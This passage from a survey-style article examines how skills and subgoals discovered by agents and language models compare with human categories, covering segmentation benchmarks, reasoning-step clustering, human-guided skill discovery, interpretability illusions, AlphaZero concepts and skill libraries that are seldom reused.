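The older methods do best on the simplest task, in which the agent collects wood twice and stone twice in any order. The extra information they receive probably helps most there. CompILE is given the order and number of segments, so it only has to place three cuts in an episode of about 17 steps. Its segment F1 was 100 percent when scored one episode at a time.

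HiSD has a large lead on the stone pickaxe tasks, but the margins of error overlap on the mixed task. The Minecraft comparison is less fair than it looks from the table. CompILE and OMPN need a list of separate actions, so the researchers turned each combination of keys and mouse movements in the data into its own action, which gave 2,385 actions. They also used an automatic search to choose HiSD's parameters for Minecraft, but set the parameters of CompILE and OMPN by hand because searching would have taken too much computation.

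Which method does better also depends on the score used. With fine labels in Minecraft, and with discovered steps paired to labels separately in each episode, OMPN has higher frame accuracy than HiSD (54 percent against 38) but lower mIoU (21 percent against 49). A few kinds of step take up most of the frames, so a method can have high frame accuracy while missing most of the steps a person would list.

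### The same number with a different meaning

Pairing skills with labels separately in each episode measures whether the cuts and groupings are right within that episode. Pairing them once for all episodes also measures whether each skill keeps the same meaning across episodes. Suppose two episodes both have the true labels WWSS, and a method labels the first AABB and the second BBAA. With separate pairings, both episodes score 100 percent. If A is paired with W and B with S in both episodes, each pair overlaps in two of the six frames it covers, so the mIoU is 33 percent.

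The table gives HiSD's mIoU under each pairing. It also gives the number of different trees Sequitur built for the 500 episodes, first from the reference labels and then from HiSD's skills.

| Task | Paired per episode | Paired once | Trees, reference labels | Trees, HiSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 68 | 58 | 9 | 9 |
| Stone pickaxe, fixed order | 67 | 65 | 1 | 36 |
| Stone pickaxe, varying order | 63 | 56 | 7 | 47 |
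| Mixed goals | 71 | 53 | 5 | 13 |
| Minecraft, broad labels | 43 | 33 | 151 | 500 |
| Minecraft, fine labels | 49 | 12 | 293 | 500 |

With fine labels, mIoU falls from 49 to 12 percent. HiSD finds roughly half of the structure within an episode, but skill 7 in one episode often corresponds to a different label from skill 7 in the next. A key to the skill numbers written from one episode would therefore be of little use for the next. This is worse for an inspector than a misplaced boundary, because a skill's name is still usable when its boundary is half a second late.

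Part of the drop may come from the 44 labels, which treat each kind of tree separately. If one found skill covers chopping any tree, it matches "mine oak log" in an oak forest and "mine birch log" in a birch forest, but a single pairing can credit only one of these. A person would say that the skill had kept its meaning. When Harvey and colleagues merged such variants into broad labels, the gap shrank from 37 points to 10, which fits this explanation, although HiSD also had fewer skills to assign in that version. The explanation is harder to apply to the 18-point gap on the mixed Craftax task, because its five labels contain no such near-duplicates.

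Small labelling errors add up in the tree counts because Sequitur does not tolerate noise. One stray segment gives an episode a different sequence and often a different tree. In Minecraft, HiSD's skills produced a different tree for each of the 500 episodes. With fine labels, these trees averaged 283 nodes, against 23 for trees built from the reference labels. The reference labels also produced 293 different trees, so much of the variety was already in the recordings.

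The fixed-order pickaxe task shows that a richer tree isn't necessarily better. All 500 episodes follow the same order, and the reference labels give a single, nearly flat tree. HiSD produces 36 trees that are about twice as deep, and Harvey and colleagues describe one of them as more informative than the flat tree. But because the true order is always the same, the 36 trees can only differ because HiSD labelled the episodes differently. Some of the layers that look like subgoals may therefore come from labelling mistakes.

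### Whether useful steps are matching steps

To test whether the discovered steps are useful, Harvey and colleagues turned each one into an option. They trained each option's policy to imitate the recorded actions, so this stage needs action data even though discovery doesn't. They also trained classifiers to recognise where an option may start and where it should stop. A second agent then learned to choose among these options. It could also choose longer options, one for each rule in the grammar, which run the rule's parts in order.

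On a Minecraft task of collecting one log, an agent using HiSD's hierarchy succeeded about 50 percent of the time. Agents using options built from the reference labels succeeded every time, and an agent limited to single actions failed. But on a wooden pickaxe task in Craftax, agents using options from HiSD's skills without the hierarchy earned an average reward of 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for agents using options from the reference labels, though the second figure varied widely between runs. An agent's success with discovered steps is therefore weak evidence that the steps match anyone's labels.

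The Minecraft agent also did not use the ends of the discovered steps. Its stopping classifiers could hardly recognise from the current view when a step had ended, with an F1 of 11 percent for HiSD's skills and 9 percent even for the reference labels, so each basic option ran for up to a fixed number of time steps.

### What the reference labels measure

Harvey and colleagues generated the labels with a program that tracks changes in the agent's inventory and its contact with blocks, rather than having people watch the recordings and mark the steps. They describe the labels as based on knowledge of the game, not universal truth. Such labels are consistent and take little effort to produce, and most people would probably agree with them for events like crafting a table. The labels fit other events less well. For example, the fine labels include mining a peony and mining a rose bush, so if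 an agent knocks down a flower on its way to a tree, the program records a step that a person would probably ignore. A method that also ignored the flower would score lower, even though it would probably match human judgement.

Walking, which takes up about 6 percent of the Minecraft frames, is difficult for a different reason. In the first-person view, walking towards wood looks exactly like walking towards stone. HiSD assigns these frames to steps using the frames around them, including later ones. Someone watching live can't see the later frames, so they may not know which step is under way until the agent arrives. A high score on a finished recording therefore doesn't mean that an observer could use the same steps to predict what happens next.

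HiSD also takes the number of skills, K, from the labels. In single runs on the fixed-order pickaxe task, which has five skills, its mIoU was 78 percent with K = 5, 40 percent with K = 4, 47 percent with K = 6 and 76 percent with K = 7. Harvey and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates overestimates, but the K = 6 result suggests that it doesn't do so reliably. For a new kind of recording, nobody would know the right number in advance. HiSD also assigns exactly one skill to each frame, so it couldn't label a robot as both walking and steadying a tray.

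### Subgoals inside a trained network

A network that learns to predict behaviour may form its own way of dividing that behaviour into steps, and researchers can look for this division in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, tested this with agents that visit coloured squares in a set order, either by moving on a grid or by controlling a simulated four-legged ant. They trained a network to predict each next action and observation from recordings without subgoal labels, then trained a simple classifier to read the current subgoal from the activations. On the grid, which has four subgoals, the classifier's accuracy rose from 30 percent in early layers to about 50 percent around the middle of the network. Its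 confidence also rose as an agent's movements revealed where it was heading.

The next experiment removed the labels. The researchers froze the network and attached a second one, a metacontroller, that adjusts the first network's activations according to a code z. A switch β determines when the code changes:

zₜ = βₜ · z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) · zₜ₋₁,

where z̃ₜ is a newly proposed code. With β = 0 the old code stays in force, and with β = 1 the new one replaces it. Training rewards accurate prediction of the recorded actions and penalises codes that carry a lot of information. Nothing tells the metacontroller how often to switch, but β settled near 0 or 1, and the switches coincided with the changes of subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call the segmentation "essentially perfect" and illustrate it with example trajectories from both environments.

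This depended on freezing the first network. When both networks trained together, most settings produced a single switch at the start, so one code covered the whole episode. The objective was the same in both cases, which suggests that the frozen network already contained the useful division and that further joint training removed the need for it.

The codes were less effective at controlling the ant than at marking the boundaries between steps. The researchers collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a particular colour, then inserted them partway through episodes in new layouts. This raised the rate of reaching the chosen colour from 23 to 36 percent. For a transition between two particular colours that never occurred in training, success rose from 10 to 24 percent. A code named "go to blue" therefore makes the ant more likely to reach blue, but still fails about two times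 in three. Kobayashi and colleagues regard the gain as significant because the codes were sampled at random. More carefully chosen codes might work better.

The subgoals in this study are also the ones that generated the data, and they are not quite the ones people would name. On the grid, each subgoal was a pair of colours that always came together in the training tasks. The metacontroller cut between pairs, so it treated each pair as one unit, as Sequitur does with items that always occur together. An onlooker who hadn't seen the whole training set would more naturally describe a pair as two steps, "go to red, then go to blue".

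### Kinds of reasoning step

Language models that write out long reasoning before answering produce another kind of recording. Researchers usually divide this text into sentences or lines, which sets the boundaries between steps in advance. The remaining question is whether groups of sentences found without supervision match human categories such as planning or checking.

Showing that a network's activations contain a human category is easier than showing that an algorithm would find that category without being given it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) defines eight categories in advance, including plan generation, active computation and self-checking, and classifiers trained on the labels recover them from the activations with high accuracy. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) clusters the steps first, then has people read and summarise each cluster, producing names such as "scenario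 description" and "option evaluation". These names sound sensible, but people who have to name a cluster will usually find a name for it. In *Step-Tagging* (2025), a language model proposes the types from the text and the researchers merge them by hand. The types overlap with earlier lists, though a model trained on human descriptions of reasoning would be likely to reproduce familiar terms.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) made a stricter comparison in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few directions from a learned list. They kept the list short, between 5 and 50 directions, so that each would act as a category of sentence. For one model with 15 categories, a language model wrote a title and description for each category. A person then did the same from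 the example sentences without seeing the language model's versions. Eight of the 15 pairs matched exactly, six matched partly and one disagreed.

When the labels didn't match, the person had usually named the subject matter, while the language model had named the function. For example, the person labelled one category "Calculate physical properties", and the model labelled it "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues take this as a sign that the model captured the deeper role. But they had prompted the model to identify the sentences' cognitive function, so the difference may reflect the instruction as much as the category. With only one human annotator, it is also impossible to tell how often two people would have agreed.

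They also checked whether the same categories appear after retraining. Across five runs with different random seeds, 93 percent of categories had a counterpart in another run, meaning a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means identical). This is encouraging evidence that the categories are stable. However, they report elsewhere that the directions within a single autoencoder were often nearly parallel, with similarities close to 1. If that was true here, even mismatched categories could pass the threshold.

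To test whether a cluster reflects subject or function, researchers can change one and hold the other fixed. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) clusters whole solutions to mathematics problems without using labels for topic or correctness. It then compares prompts that request a particular approach with prompts that only reword the problem. If the clusters represent approaches, requesting an approach should move solutions between clusters, but rewording the problem shouldn't. This checks the interpretation better than reading examples does, because a plausible name for a cluster of geometry problems could describe either the geometry or the method.

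In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared discovered directions with categories and then tried to use the directions to control behaviour. They trained a larger sparse autoencoder, with 2,048 directions, on a small reasoning model. GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other. Directions active during reflection and backtracking were clearly separate from the rest but overlapped with each other, so the network's main division is coarser than the researchers' definitions. Some directions were also organised by response length, which isn't a kind of step.

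To control reflection, they averaged the directions that were active in reflection but not in backtracking, and strengthened or weakened that component as the model wrote. On a set of competition problems, the model produced 90.5 reflection steps without intervention, 166.9 with the strongest boost and 58.6 with the strongest suppression. These changes are large and match the label, and directions learned from mathematics had similar effects on science and logic questions. In their worked example, though, suppression also shortened the whole response, so a lower count of reflection steps could partly mean fewer steps of every kind. Another direction, which they selected because it made the model more confident, cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, so increasing "confidence" also removed most of the model's checking.

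## Giving skills human names, before discovery or after it

Discovery algorithms number their skills, and people have to supply the names. Some researchers build human categories into training by giving the agent more reward for behaviour people would call running or jumping. People will probably recognise the resulting skills, but we learn little from this about what the agent would have learned without those categories. Other researchers let the agent learn its own skills and look for descriptions afterwards, but a name based on a few examples may be wrong.

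### Labelling behaviour during training

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, have a person sort an agent's behaviour while the agent is still learning. Their method, SRSD, first rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states and for making its codes recognisable from its movements. The labeller then receives 25-step segments of behaviour and assigns each one the best-fitting category from a list of relevant behaviours, or marks it "irrelevant" if it shows none of them.

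A network called the semantic predictor learns from these labels. It gives every step a score q(c | s, a) for each category c, including "irrelevant", and adds up the scores over a segment σ:

p(c | σ) = exp(Σ q(c | s, a)) / Σ exp(Σ q(c′ | s, a)),

where the outer sum in the denominator runs over all categories c′. The predictor can then judge behaviour that no person has labelled, and its scores provide a third reward for the agent:

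r = log [ exp q(c_z | s, a) / Σ exp q(c′ | s, a) ].

Here c_z is the category that the agent is meant to perform under code z. Suppose one step scores 2 for running, 0 for jumping and 0 for irrelevant. The predictor's probability of running is then e² / (e² + 2), or about 0.79. For this step, the agent receives log 0.79 = −0.24 if its code is assigned to running and −2.24 if its code is assigned to jumping. The weight on this reward rises from zero as labels accumulate.

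Every code needs an assigned category because the agent could otherwise satisfy the predictor by using every code for the easiest relevant behaviour. SRSD therefore reserves part of the code for the category and divides the codes equally among the categories. In a code of 32 numbers with four categories, the last four numbers are a single 1 and three 0s, and the position of the 1 gives the category. The other 28 vary freely, so the agent can learn several ways of running.

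This solves part of the numbering problem in DIAYN, where swapping two codes leaves the objective unchanged. In SRSD, swapping the running codes with the jumping codes would lower the reward. But the free numbers still have no fixed meaning, so a person who requests running can't tell from the code which kind they will get.

### Why labels scale better than preferences

Many systems learn what people want from pairwise preferences, in which a person sees two segments and says which is better. Hussonnois and colleagues argue that this becomes inefficient when there are many kinds of good behaviour. Let p be the share of segments that are irrelevant and n the number of relevant categories, all equally common. A labelled segment is informative about some relevant category with probability 1 − p, whatever n is. They model a preference query as a comparison within one chosen category, such as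 "which of these is better running?" It is informative only if the first segment belongs to that category and the second doesn't, which has probability

(1 − p)/n · [1 − (1 − p)/n].

With p = 0.5 and 16 categories, a label is informative half the time and a preference about 3 percent of the time.

The comparison slightly favors labels because it counts a label as informative if it concerns any relevant category. For each category separately, 1,400 queries would provide about 44 useful labels or 2.7 useful preferences. Labels are still far more efficient, but a longer list of categories requires more of them.

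In a test of this, the categories were sectors of a circular room for the agent to visit. A preference-based method covered the sectors much less well once there were four or more, while SRSD covered them more evenly with as many as 16. SRSD also learned skills for simulated bodies, such as running forward and backflipping for the cheetah.

In these main experiments, a program simulated human feedback by calculating each label from the reward function of an existing benchmark task, with some randomness to imitate human inconsistency. In a small additional test, members of the research team labelled 400 segments in about 20 minutes, for a room with four sectors. The resulting skills looked similar to those trained on simulated labels, although the human and simulated labels disagreed 30 percent of the time, partly because people often accepted paths that ended just outside the target sector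 and the program rejected them. The method therefore tolerates some disagreement about where a category ends, but the labellers knew the task well, and sectors of a room are easier to tell apart than walking and running.

### Preferences, recordings and written descriptions

The preference-based method in that comparison is HaSD, which Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, had designed for a different purpose. It adds a reward learned from preferences to the distance-based reward of LSD:

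r = α · r_preference + (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

A higher α makes the skills more acceptable to people but usually less diverse. One version of HaSD takes α as an input, so a user can choose the balance after training.

In a room with hazardous areas, a controller using HaSD's skills reached 98.5 percent of its goals with an average safety cost of 6.7, compared with 99.5 percent and 12.0 for LSD. The controller received no information about the hazards, so the lower cost came from the skills. Another method, which put preferences ahead of diversity, had a lower cost of 3.9 but reached only 69 percent of its goals. These preferences were also simulated, and with only 40 of them HaSD was about as poorly aligned as LSD.

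HaSD assumes that people can rank behaviours on one scale from worse to better. This suits a rule such as "stay out of the red areas", but a preference for one segment over another doesn't identify the kind of behaviour in either. A person could therefore have a set of acceptable skills and still not know what to call any of them.

Recordings of people carry more information. Rho and colleagues used 20 short motion recordings to train a simulated human body, on which DIAYN and METRA had produced disordered movements. Before the body moves, a network learns to place every moment of a recording near a single point on a sphere and to keep different recordings apart. That point is the recording's code. When given a code, the agent earns reward for reaching states that the network places near it, so it learns to imitate the recording. Codes that lie between those of the recordings produce new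 behaviour.

The only sidestepping recording showed a person moving to the right, but codes sampled near it produced sidestepping in several directions, with various turns. Rho and colleagues then trained a controller to reach goals in a 20-metre square while walking backwards. When a goal appeared in front of the body, the body took a long detour rather than turn round and walk forwards. With skills from one rival method, it walked backwards only when the goal was behind it. "Walk backwards" therefore described behaviour better with the skills from Rho's method than with the rival's, even in situations that the recordings didn't cover. This was partly because the controller earned extra reward during training for choosing codes close to the requested recording.

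This method assumes that codes close to a recording produce the same kind of behaviour, and the results support this for the motions tested. Users need a recording of each kind of behaviour they want. The paper leaves combinations, such as punching while walking, for future work.

Written descriptions are much easier to supply. FoG, the method in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025), multiplies METRA's reward by a score that is 1 in states that fit a description and 0 in states that don't. When the state consists of named quantities, a language model writes the scoring rule as code. To stop a simulated cheetah from flipping over, for example, it wrote a rule that checks whether the body has tilted by more than 90 degrees. When the agent sees only images, CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, determines whether an image is closer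 to "agent stands normally" or "agent flips over".

In the image-based version of the cheetah task, METRA's agent flipped in more than 70 percent of episodes. FoG's agent flipped less than any other agent that learned to move widely, and it covered about as much ground as METRA's. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid to move in a "twisted" posture and had ten people compare videos of it with videos of METRA's humanoid. They chose FoG's as more twisted 90 percent of the time. For a puppet trained to show a running posture, the figure was 70 percent.

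These comparisons are useful because people other than the algorithm's designers judged whether the behaviour fitted a word. But choosing the more twisted of two bodies is easier than coming up with the word "twisted" after watching one. The result for running is also weak if each person made a single choice, because at least seven out of ten people choosing at random would favour FoG about 17 percent of the time.

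FoG assumes that the language or vision model applies words as people do. It also scores one state at a time, so it may miss descriptions of a process, such as "walk to the door and come back". Some of its descriptions were stand-ins for what the researchers wanted. To keep the cheetah out of one area, they used phrases about blue and orange ground, because colour was the only visible sign of location. A person told that the cheetah "avoids the dangerous side" might expect it to do so on grey ground too, but the training gives no reason to think it would.

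### When people supply the categories

Skills trained by these methods are poor evidence that machines and people naturally divide behaviour in the same way. If an agent earns reward for running and learns to run, the match shows that the reward worked, not that "running" would have emerged from the structure of the body or its environment, as doorways seem to emerge from the structure of a building.

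SRSD's label counts suggest that such a match is far from automatic. When the researchers randomly chose segments to label, only 15 percent of those from a four-legged body and 2 percent of those from a hopper belonged to any of the four relevant categories. The remaining segments may still have been meaningful, because the categories came from benchmark tasks and people can easily name other behaviors, such as a hopper falling over or standing still.

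The choice of categories also depends on what someone wants from the agent. In SRSD, backflipping was one of the cheetah's relevant categories, while in FoG, flipping was a fault to eliminate. People can recognise a flip in both cases, so "relevant" means useful for a particular purpose rather than understandable to a person.

A fixed list can also hide behaviour from the people inspecting it. SRSD combines everything outside the list into one category, so a harmless wobble and a dangerous fall can get the same label. To save the labeller's time, the system discards segments its predictor classes as irrelevant before choosing which ones to show. This raised the share of relevant segments to more than half for every body tested. But if the agent develops an unfamiliar behaviour and the predictor classes it as irrelevant, the labeller may never see it. In the human test, people could add categories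 up to a set maximum, but this helps only with behaviour they are shown.

The researchers acknowledge that SRSD learns only skills that are meaningful to people, and consider this desirable when the aim is aligned behaviour. That is reasonable for a household robot, whose owner wants it to carry cups and doesn't care how it would divide the task by itself. It is less suitable for studying an unfamiliar agent, because the behaviour that most needs attention may not be among those skills.

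Some results do go beyond what people supplied. From a single example of sidestepping, Rho's body learned to sidestep in directions that no recording showed. A stricter test of natural agreement would be to leave out a whole category, such as sidestepping, and check whether the agent developed it from recordings of walking and running.

### Describing an agent in the user's vocabulary

The other approach looks for a description of the agent's behaviour without changing that behaviour. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) starts with facts a user already understands and works out what the agent can do in those terms. One example is a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the hero, Link, must defeat a monster called Ganon, pick up a key and leave through a door. The starting facts include "Link has the key",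 "Ganon is alive" and "Link is next to Ganon".

The agent first solves random tasks, and the algorithm translates every state along the way into this vocabulary. It then merges consecutive states that have the same translation. Turning on the spot, for example, changes the picture on the screen but none of the listed facts. Each remaining change becomes a candidate capability, which is roughly a skill described by its conditions and effects. Finally, the algorithm replaces particular objects and places with variables, so the same capability can apply to different cells of the grid.

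Watching the agent is not enough to determine the conditions. If Ganon was alive every time Link attacked, the recordings can't show whether that was necessary. The algorithm therefore considers three possibilities for each fact: it must be true, it must be false, or it doesn't matter. To test two of these possibilities, the algorithm has the agent try to get from one state to another, choosing the states so that the two imply different outcomes. If the agent succeeds where one possibility implies it can't, the algorithm discards that possibility.

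In one resulting description, a player next to a living monster can act so that the monster dies and its cell becomes empty. A person can summarise this as "defeat Ganon". Because the person names the skill after the algorithm has tested the conditions behind it, the name is more trustworthy than one based only on videos of successful attacks.

Verma and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help people reason about behaviour. They recruited 108 people online and analysed the answers of 84. One group of 43 read descriptions of six discovered capabilities and chose a short summary for each. The other 41 did the same for the agent's keystrokes. Everyone then saw five pairs of pictures, each showing a start and an end state, and chose which sequence of capabilities or keystrokes would lead from one to the other. The capability group gave more correct answers and was faster on all five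 questions.

This tests prediction, since participants had to apply the summaries to new pairs of states. But the comparison group had only keystrokes, and almost any sensible larger unit would probably be easier to plan with. The answer options also differed between groups. The researchers could have separated the value of the discovered units from the value of having fewer steps by giving a third group equally long capabilities that divided the task in other places.

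The descriptions also cover only what the agent can do, so someone who knows that Link can defeat Ganon still doesn't know whether Link will fetch the key first. The algorithm can find only capabilities that the vocabulary can express, so a user's words still shape the result, even though they no longer affect training. For example, Link has to face Ganon to attack, but the vocabulary has no word for direction, so "turn to face the monster" can't appear as a capability, although a person might count it as a step. The tests covered simple, fully visible games with predictable outcomes, and the agents followed hand-written rules or a search procedure rather than learned skills.

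### Names that fit only the examples

Verma's method can test a description by questioning the agent. Researchers more often name a discovered unit by looking for what the cases that strongly activate it have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, documented how this can go wrong with single units, called neurons, in Google's language model BERT. The naming procedure is the same, although neurons are not skills.

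In questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash, so a reader would suspect that the neuron had something to do with song titles. In sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to dated events, such as a football stadium announcement and a wartime plane crash. In novels, it responded to sentences about people taking out or handing over objects, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. A name based on the examples from one collection fitted those examples well but failed on the other two collections.

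The researchers then checked how common this was. They looked at sets of ten sentences, each set from a single collection, without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction through the model's activations or a random draw of sentences. Two people annotated each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that most activated a neuron | 25 | 80% |
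| Sentences furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Sentences drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, although nobody had any reason to think the directions represented anything. Finding a pattern is therefore not enough to show that a neuron has a meaning, even though most neurons would seem to have one if they were compared only with random sentences. Across four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

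Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences near each other, so a few neighbouring sentences are likely to share a theme, and each collection occupies its own region. Similarly, if a visitor listed the ten northernmost restaurants in each of several cities, they might all be Vietnamese in one city and all Italian in another, because similar restaurants often cluster together, but "north" doesn't mean either cuisine. The researchers list annotator error as a third cause.

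The team also counted how often a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27 percent of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23 percent in one Wikipedia-based collection, but for only 7 percent in both. A few names would therefore hold across collections, and finding them requires testing on more than one.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by drawing its examples from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. It also studies neurons that each predict one particular next word, and these neurons should have more consistent meanings. The examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, but the paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron is most active in only one kind of text.

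The same mistake can occur with learned skills when all the example videos come from one environment. Yang and colleagues report a related failure in a rival method called DoDont, which trains a classifier on videos of desired and undesired behaviour. In the image-based cheetah task, the classifier used the colour of the ground to tell normal postures from flips. This worked on the training videos, but the classifier gave high scores to undesired behaviour it hadn't seen, and the agent flipped in more than 35 percent of episodes. The label "normal posture" fitted the training examples even though the classifier was relying on ground colour.

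When researchers ask people to name a discovered skill from clips, a useful control would be to also show them clips grouped by a random direction in the same code space. If people name the random groups just as readily, their ability to name the skill isn't evidence that it is a meaningful unit.

### Learning a concept that has no name

People may also be able to learn a machine's unit without first translating it into familiar words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Because it learned without human games, its knowledge need not be organised as it is in chess books.

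The researchers represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activations. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse alternative and looked for a direction along which the preferred line scored higher. They favoured directions that used few of the network's units. Such a concept can concern a plan spanning several moves, so it is closer to a skill than a fact about a single position is.

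Many directions can separate good lines from bad ones, so most candidates may not correspond to anything that could be taught. Schut and colleagues therefore trained a weaker chess network on positions that illustrated each candidate concept, then checked whether it chose AlphaZero's moves in other positions illustrating the same concept. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Another filter kept only concepts that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. It removed 27.1 percent of the remainder, which would leave 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

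Four top grandmasters then took part in a three-phase study. They first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the selected concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the last phase than in the first. The paper describes one concept that the grandmasters learned and one that they didn't.

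The grandmasters learned from examples, without a name or definition, and the final phase used positions they hadn't studied. In the terms used for skills, they became better at predicting what the machine would do in new situations. So a machine's concept doesn't need a human name for people to learn to understand it.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts. There were only four participants, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have taught them something about its general style. Testing grandmasters on a different concept from the one they studied could separate the two effects. The participants were also among the people best equipped to learn from chess positions, and the concepts had already passed a test of teachability, so the result doesn't suggest that an ordinary user could learn an arbitrary skill from a robot by watching a few examples.

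Most of a machine's concepts may be harder to reach than those selected for the study. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. If a concept is present in half of the positions, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The deeper layers contribute more to the network's playing strength, so a person who looked only for familiar concepts would find them most easily in the layers that explain less about why it plays well.

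## Skills that language models write for themselves

Unlike the chess concepts that the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, skills that language models write for themselves come with names and instructions, so anyone who can read them can say what they are for.

A skill file can be easy to read and still not be a unit of the agent's behaviour, for example if the agent never opens it after writing it. Someone who picks out "boil the water" as a step expects it to come up in other recipes and other kitchens, and expects the recipe to go wrong without it. Similarly, a written skill is a unit of behaviour if the agent uses it repeatedly, if it helps on tasks or in agents other than the ones it came from, and if removing it changes the results.

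### Writing, checking, storing and retrieving

Many systems follow a cycle that dates back to Voyager (2023), the Minecraft agent with a library of program code. Before storing a program, Voyager's language model ran it in the game and revised it based on what happened.

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a current version for general computer work. When no stored skill suits the task, the agent writes a short specification of the skill it needs, including its inputs and outputs. The system turns this into a folder with an instruction file and, where useful, scripts and tests. It runs the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage, and adds the skill to the library only once they pass. If a test fails, the agent reads the error, edits the skill and tries again. On later tasks, the agent looks through a catalogue of stored skills, opens the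 file of one that seems to fit, and follows its instructions or runs its scripts. It also keeps notes on how each skill has performed.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that passing these checks doesn't guarantee a correct skill. A skill made only of text has no tests to pass, so the system relies on weaker evidence, such as whether the steps ran without errors. For code, the system generates both the script and its tests, so the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

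A file from such a library might look like this invented one:

```
---
name: clean-survey-export
description: Tidy a survey file before analysis. Use when
  the file has one row per respondent.
---
1. Delete rows that have no ID.
2. Convert all dates to the form 2026-03-31.
3. If several rows share an ID, keep only the last one.
4. Run scripts/check.py. Stop when it finds no errors.
```

A reader can use this file to predict what the agent will do with a duplicate ID, if the agent follows the file. But the file doesn't state the assumption that each respondent has a separate ID. Suppose a housing survey has one row per resident and gives every member of a household the same ID. The description still fits, and step 3 deletes all but one person in each household. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) cites research by Wen that found people need both explicit preconditions and structured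 formatting to understand skills.

### Libraries with almost no reuse

The people who wrote programs for the Lightbot robot liked to reuse their subroutines. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined whether two language-model systems also reuse what they store, as their designers intended. LEGO-Prover writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and stores lemmas, small proved results that later proofs could use. TroVE answers mathematics questions by writing Python programs, and stores helper functions. The papers that introduced these systems had reported higher accuracy than methods without a library.

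LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas. According to its published logs, the model received only 1,233 of them as input when it produced its successful proofs. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. The number of reused lemmas rises to six if a lemma counts as reused when its name reappears, which allows for small edits.

TroVE's logs weren't public, so the researchers ran the system again on 3,201 questions. It finished with 15 functions, but only two of them contributed to later correct solutions. A test for perfect squares did so once, and a test for prime numbers did so twice. Both are familiar human concepts and easy to name.

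The researchers then tested both systems without reuse. LEGO-Prover solved only one problem fewer when each problem had its own separate store of lemmas. This test was small, with 12 problems and two trials, and so few problems give a library less chance to help. For TroVE, they kept the usual 15 attempts per question but stopped the model from using the library. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested. They suggested that LEGO-Prover had instead benefited from self-correction, because it retries failed lemmas, and TroVE from choosing the most common answer among its attempts.

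A year later, the same team studied LEGO-Prover more closely in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025). They first checked whether the model could use a lemma at all. With GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover found 189 proofs over three runs. Of these, 13 contained a retrieved lemma word for word, and 47 contained the name of one. No lemma appeared word for word in two proofs. One lemma's name did appear in two, but in a faulty step that an automatic repair removed from the final proof.

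LEGO-Prover had argued that lemmas also help as examples to adapt. To test for this "soft" reuse, the researchers measured what share of a lemma's words they would have to delete or replace to make it match part of a proof. If two of a lemma's ten words differ, the score is 20 percent. Lemmas that the model had received matched at least one proof more closely than lemmas it hadn't received, so the model did adapt them. The advantage disappeared when the researchers required a match with two different proofs, so the lemmas the model wrote were too specific to help with more than one problem.

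The second study also attributed LEGO-Prover's success to extra computation rather than self-correction, the earlier explanation. With GPT-4o, each attempt used about six times as much computation as a simpler method that asks the model directly for a proof. On a fifth of the test problems, with 50 attempts each, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3 percent and the simpler method 23.1 percent. When both methods used the same amount of computation, LEGO-Prover solved only 23.8 percent. The thousands of clear statements in its library therefore had little to do with its results, and reading them would reveal little about how it proved theorems.

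These studies don't rule out that language models can write reusable skills. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's questions had little in common, and that standard Python libraries already covered what they did share. Options in reinforcement learning also depend on tasks sharing parts.

### Skills written before the task

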